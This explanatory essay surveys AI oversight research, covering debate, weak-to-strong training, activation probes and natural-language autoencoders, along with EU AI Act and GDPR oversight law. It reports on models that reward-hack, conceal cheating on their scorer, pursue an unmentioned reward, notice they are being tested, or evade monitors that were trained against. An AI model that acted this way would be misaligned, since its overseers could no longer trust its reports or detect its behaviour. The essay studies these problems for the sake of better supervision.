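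In the original design, the judge checks only a small part of the argument. Suppose one model claims a total for 1,024 numbers and the other disputes it. The first then states a total for each half of the list, and the second chooses which half to challenge. If the original total was wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong too, so an honest challenger always has a wrong total to challenge. The models repeat this on the chosen half, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up.

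Most arguments do not divide neatly into steps. In *Debate update* (2020), Beth Barnes described the main difficulty, which is that a dishonest debater can present a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. A proof assistant avoids this by checking every step, but it only works on formal arguments.

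Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested a simpler form of debate. The judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story without reading the story. Two language models that had the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation as genuine or not. For comparison, some judges dealt with a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy. These are the shares of questions that judges got right:

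| What the judge had | Language model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | At least 89% (estimate) |

Without help, the model judges did no better than guessing. Debate closed about 62% of the gap between their unaided accuracy and their accuracy when they could read the story. Human judges did better than models under every arrangement, and they were also fairly good at knowing when they were right. In debates where they only read the transcript, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions and got 94% of those right. Their accuracy on the rest must have been about 77%.

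Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one a judge would probably like best. This made judges less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debate, because in debate it helped the side with the right answer more. Training a single assistant to please its users may therefore make it harder to supervise, while training two opposing models in the same way might help somewhat.

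The comparison is somewhat unfair to consultancy, because a real assistant is seldom wrong half the time. Suppose judges accept 95% of a consultant's correct answers and reject 61% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is then 78% if the consultant is right half the time, but 93% if it is right 95% of the time, which is higher than their accuracy with debate. So debate is most useful when the supervisor has no idea how far to trust the model. But in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Goodman and Shah, 2024), the models chose which answer to argue for, and debate still convinced judges of a wrong answer less often than consultancy did.

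A more serious objection is that Khan's judges lacked only the text. They could understand any sentence of the story once they saw it, and a trusted program verified the quotations. Without that program, a debater could invent a different story. Kenton and colleagues also tried debate on mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. But it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only on tasks where, as in Khan's study, the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and results on the other tasks were mixed. Debate seems to be good at getting missing evidence to a judge, but less reliable at helping a judge who has the evidence and can't follow it.

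*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference stated in its title. If this result holds up, experiments with weak models as judges may underestimate how much debate can help people, but companies will not be able to save money by replacing human judges with weak models.

The assumption that lies are harder to defend is in doubt. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when the listener was unsure. False claims did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth, but participants had at least 90% confidence in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. These were conversations with one model, so they are closer to consultancy than to debate, where an opponent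 can point out the lie. But most supervision also involves one model, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept an assistant's answer is in effect the judge in a consultancy.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

Another approach is to train a model on human labels despite their mistakes, in the hope that it will learn to do better than its teachers. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had no superhuman model to supervise, so they used a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019, to supervise the much stronger GPT-4. The weak model first learned a task from correct answers. It then labelled new examples, often wrongly, and they trained GPT-4 on those labels.

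The measure of success was the share of lost performance that the strong model recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has closed half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

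On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for keeping to its own confident answers where they conflicted with the labels. But students recovered only about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and almost nothing on chess puzzles if the supervisor was very weak. The preference result is discouraging because companies use such predictions to train their chatbots.

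A student can beat its teacher because it already knows a lot from its earlier training, and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Whether this works depends on the pattern of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose people mislabel 10% of the vault cases at random. A truthful model agrees with 90% of the labels, and no rule could do better on new cases, so training favors truthful answers. Now suppose people instead mislabel the 10% of cases in which somebody has tampered with the camera. A truthful model still agrees with 90% of the labels, but a human simulator agrees with 100%, so training favors copying people's errors even though the labels are as accurate as before.

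Burns and colleagues raised this objection themselves. Human errors may be especially easy for a language model to copy, because the text it has read is full of them. That text also contains correct answers to questions like the ones in the experiment, but no human has written down the answers to questions that only a superhuman model could solve, so the student might have less to draw on. The recovered share can also be calculated only when somebody knows the right answers, and nobody would know them in real use.

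The models in this experiment are old, but how far training carries over to new situations is still an open question. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside neural networks, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This finding concerns training in general rather than weak labels, but a supervisor who can label only easy cases needs training to generalise well to the hard ones.

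### Probes for a single concept

A supervisor can try to read a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it works through a text, instead of relying on what the model writes. A probe is a simple formula that checks these numbers for one concept. *The Story So Far* gives the example of an imaginary AI with three neurons. Researchers give it many texts about cats, average its activations and get [0.8, 0, 0.35], which they treat as the direction for "cat". To score a new activation, they can multiply each of its numbers by the number in the same position in the cat direction and add the results. An activation of [0.9, 0.1, 0.3] scores 0.83 and one of [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores 0.08, so the AI is probably processing something about cats in the first case but not the second. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same and takes very little compute.

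Companies have begun to use probes in practice. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a Google DeepMind system that screens for requests about cyberattacks. Both are meant to detect misuse by people rather than bad intentions in the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) is closer to the vault problem because it studies cheating by the model itself. Reward hacking means earning a good score by cheating instead of doing the task, and Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies it. The company sells tools of this kind, so it has an interest in the result.

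A probe trained on examples labelled by people has the same weakness as the reporter in the vault. It may learn to detect "a person would say the diamond is gone" instead of "the diamond is gone", because the two coincide wherever the labels are right. Cheating on a programming task is easier to label correctly, because an investigator can usually read the code afterwards and establish what happened. Good results on such tasks don't show that a probe would work for facts that nobody can establish.

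Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter that uses the later stages of the predictor's calculation, since the predictor presumably computes what happens to the diamond before it computes what the camera shows. Their counterexample is a robber who first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. At that point the predictor may not have computed whether he will steal it, but it can already predict what the owner will believe. A reporter penalised for using later stages will therefore report that the diamond is safe.

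### Translating activity into words

A probe can detect only what its designer chose to test for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that writes a description of whatever an activation contains. One language model turns the activation *h* into a short text, and another turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*. The two train together to minimize the average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. Reconstructions are scored on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions leave out a good deal.

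No person rates the descriptions during this training, so the models are not rewarded for sounding believable. This removes the most direct pressure toward a human simulator. But the objective also doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean, so the two models could develop a private code. In early experiments, some descriptions drifted into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both models on ordinary summaries. To test for a code, they then paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

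One experiment tested whether the model uses the information in the descriptions. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, for a random odd number, but the model's instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers edited a description so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the old and new versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit, meant to change the rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

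The method has also helped to explain faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote anything in Russian. This was only a clue, but it led the researchers to look for faulty training examples. They found proof in the training data, where some questions had been translated into English but their answers had not.

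In another test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to hide this. Agents with the descriptions could identify the cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The result depended on reading the right part of the network, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned the model's individual quirks but not the flaws in the scoring program that led to them.

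### What nobody can check about a model's beliefs

The descriptions often contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than details, and that claims which recur in neighbouring descriptions are more likely to be true. They could learn this by checking the descriptions against the text, but there is nothing comparable for checking claims about what the model believes.

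This matters most for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because tests are worthless if a model behaves well only during them. The descriptions indicated awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in writing. In ordinary coding sessions, the descriptions indicated awareness in two of 50, or 4%, which the researchers used as a rough estimate of noise. But with only 50 sessions, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate only slightly above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence of awareness.

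The researchers could not observe the model's beliefs, so they changed conditions that should affect them. When they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, the measured awareness of being tested fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried. When they artificially strengthened or weakened the model's internal signs of being in a test, the measure moved in the expected direction. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but they do not make it calibrated. A 20% reading does not mean that the model thinks a test is 20% likely, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

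### Monitors as a supporting defence

According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems right, because the descriptions are often wrong in detail. A monitor that makes many errors can still be useful if a person or another tool investigates what it flags, as happened with the Russian answers. Treating the absence of a flag as proof that nothing is wrong would be much riskier.

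The team also announced in December 2026 that it would give priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. It had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier written that recent breakthroughs gave that goal a real chance of success. Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn toward practical problems by December 2025. Two of the leading teams have therefore stopped counting on a complete explanation arriving in time, although neither has shown that one is impossible.

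These proposals are urgent partly because models may be revealing less of their reasoning in what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Supervisors will therefore have to depend more on models' activations. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. Developers could also make a monitor unreliable by training a model until the monitor stops flagging its behaviour, since the model might keep the bad behaviour and lose only the signal that the monitor detects.

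Methods of reading activations are still improving. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented a better way to list the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations, though they asked readers to treat the result as preliminary. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on full understanding too soon. His working hypothesis is that the field misread the evidence when it concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, researchers could check a description of a model's activity against the mechanism that produced it, which would be a much better test than asking whether the description sounds plausible.

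## Europe's legal duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that score people's credit or sort job applications, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, such as banks and hospitals, who use it.

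### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the AI Act's human oversight requirement in force since July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight should prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It particularly targets risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

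Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Providers build some into the system where technically feasible, and can leave others to the deployer. For example, a provider of hiring software might make the program flag applications it could not read properly, and instruct employers to have a recruiter look at them.

The system must also enable its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. They must be able to

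- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- stop it, with a button or something similar, so that it comes to rest in a safe state.

These clauses describe what overseers must be able to do, but don't specify what share of errors they must catch. The clause on automation bias is probably the weakest, since telling people to verify a machine's instructions made no reliable difference in Skitka's flight simulator study.

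A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a camera feed to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But European or national lawmakers can waive this rule where they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, areas in which a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom.

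Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior employee who is allowed to reject the system's output but gets into trouble for doing so would presumably not qualify.

### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under European safety law. Software that reads mammograms will probably belong to the second group. The Commission can also limit the duties for some of these products if the existing safety law protects people equally well.

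A system put on the market before its compliance date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit is sold before that date, later copies of the same model are also exempt, so a bank could use an unchanged scoring program from 2027 indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives providers a reason to avoid changing old software, and its reach will depend largely on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

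The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. The separate duty to have competent people oversee high-risk systems remains.

### The credit score that counted as a decision

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers some of the same decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still contest the decision, give their side and demand that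 a human intervene.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made it harder for a company to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sends the score to lenders.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) arose after a lender refused OQ a loan because of negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

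The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if the final refusal came from the lender. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The judges also pointed out that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it either because it generally did not have the information. The bank's employees were in effect supervisors who approved a choice without seeing the evidence behind it.

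Such scoring is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies, according to the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The judges left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

Under the ruling, what matters is how much the score actually influences the decision, not just who formally approves it, but the ruling does not explain how to measure that influence. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Counting how often the bank and the score agree would not be enough to measure the score's influence. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with a low score. If its staff would have refused 90 of them without seeing the score, the score made little difference, but if they would have refused only 40, it decided most of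 the cases. To find out, the bank would have to let staff judge some applications without the score. The 97% approval rate for coding agents is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### The objection that people cannot do the job

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. Agencies can get around the restrictions by having someone rubber-stamp the result. Discretion often makes matters worse. For example, American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same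 risk score.

Meaningful oversight is supposed to mean that people can override the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. Green argues that people tend to override at the wrong times, that explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice, and that over-reliance persists after training. But in one evaluation he cites, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He leaves open how far better design could improve oversight.

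Some guidance goes further and treats a person's overly frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. This could encourage staff to override the algorithm just to look independent. If an algorithm chooses correctly between two options 90% of the time, and staff reverse a tenth of its choices at random, accuracy falls to 82%.

Green's second objection is that an oversight rule can make a poor system seem acceptable. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies were responsible for its use.

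Requiring two people to confirm each match would not have made such a system reliable. Of 100 matches, 4 would be right and 96 wrong. Suppose each checker accepts 90% of right matches and 30% of wrong ones, and the two err independently. They would then both accept about three right matches and nine wrong ones, so only 27% of the confirmed matches would be right. That share would be lower if the same resemblance misled both checkers.

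Green would shift accountability for the system from the person overseeing it to the agency. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to publish its reasons, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval.

His criticism applies most strongly to rules that allow a doubtful system as long as somebody watches it. It applies less to the AI Act, which has other requirements for high-risk systems and uses oversight mainly for the risks that remain. But a provider may still be tempted to count the overseer as protection against errors that no overseer could notice.

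### Using only tools that are significantly better than people

In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues proposed that, with a few exceptions, people should use algorithmic tools in high-stakes decisions only where the tools are significantly better than people at the task. This condition does not depend on the overseer's vigilance. Users watch an obviously unreliable tool closely, and a nearly perfect one does little harm if they stop watching. Zerilli and colleagues worry most about tools in between, which are right often enough to make people complacent but still make serious mistakes.

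In the formula for overrides, this is like assuming that the supervisor never intervenes, so the only question is whether the machine alone is clearly more accurate than the person who would otherwise decide. This is a sensible starting point when the supervisor cannot interpret the evidence.

Zerilli and colleagues make an exception for tools that are plainly imperfect but have information people lack, such as patterns in a large database of past offenders. Users tend to stay alert with these tools and can combine that information with their own. But users may become complacent again as the tools improve, perhaps without anyone noticing.

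They also suggest dividing a decision into parts and giving the machine only those at which it is clearly better. The person could not change the machine's part and might not even see it. That would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires overseers to be able to disregard or reverse a system's output "in any particular situation". The law therefore protects the power to override a system even where overriding it would usually make the result worse.

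The condition is also hard to apply where nobody can establish the right answer. A bank learns which of its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. People disagree about the right prison sentence, so it may be impossible to show that a machine is better at choosing one.

### What oversight does besides catching errors

Even overseers who correct few errors can help make an organisation accountable. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must monitor a high-risk system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the authorities. These duties fall on the organisation, which partly addresses Green's worry about blame, although an employer could still scapegoat the employee overseeing the system.

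Oversight also gives people someone to complain to. For many decisions about individuals, deployers must tell the people affected that a high-risk system is being used. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 loans and 50 of the refusals are wrong. If 60% of the wrongly refused applicants complain, and 10% of the others do, the bank receives 125 complaints, 30 of them justified. A reviewer would find an error in 24% of the complaints, compared with 5% of refusals picked at random. Complainants may also bring evidence the system lacked, such as proof that a debt belongs to somebody else.

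The reviewer in this example would never see the other 20 wrong refusals. Green objects that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review, and that a review comes only after the harm. Complaints are therefore useful alongside testing, but they are not a good replacement for it.

A person may also recognise an unusual case, for instance when the model treats a fall in an applicant's income as a sign of financial trouble but the cause was parental leave. Green accepts that officials need discretion for circumstances that rule-makers did not foresee, but doubts that they can reliably weigh such facts alongside an algorithm's advice. Overseers might do better if they are told to look for particular facts that the system does not receive than if they are asked in general terms to second-guess it.

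### Complying when nobody can interpret the evidence

A model that predicts breast cancer from a mammogram with no visible tumour is a hard case for Article 14. A radiologist cannot see why it has given one woman a five-year risk of 3% and another 8%, but the article requires overseers to "properly understand" the system's "relevant capacities and limitations" and to interpret its output. On a natural reading, she needs to know that about 8 in 100 women with the second score should develop cancer within five years, how well this has held for different groups of women, and which scanners the model was tested on, but not how the model reached each estimate. A court might read "properly understand" more strictly, and it is doubtful that any hospital could then comply.

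A radiologist needs similar care when using the power to disregard the estimate. If she rejected every high score on a normal-looking image, she would throw away the information the model was meant to add. She would have better grounds for rejecting a score if the image belonged to another patient, the developers had never tested the model on that scanner, or she knew something relevant from the patient's history that the model lacked.

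Stopping the system is safe only if the hospital can manage without it. In the MASAI trial, AI cut the number of readings by 44%. A screening programme that reduced its staff to match might have too few radiologists to take over if the AI were stopped.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the hospital has a training course, a warning about automation bias and a stop button. In an experiment, the hospital could plant 100 faults, such as swapped or damaged images, and count how many the radiologists catch. If they caught 60, their true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The hospital should also count how often the radiologists reject sound estimates, since a radiologist who rejected everything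 would catch every fault.

Even this would test only faults that a person can notice. Someone would also have to compare the risk estimates with later diagnoses to look for systematic errors, and have the authority to withdraw the model. This would be useful human oversight, though it would come years after the first estimates.

The European Commission is to issue guidelines on how to apply Article 14, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already produced its *Human oversight guideline*. If regulators require only a checklist, a hospital could comply without finding out whether its overseers catch errors.
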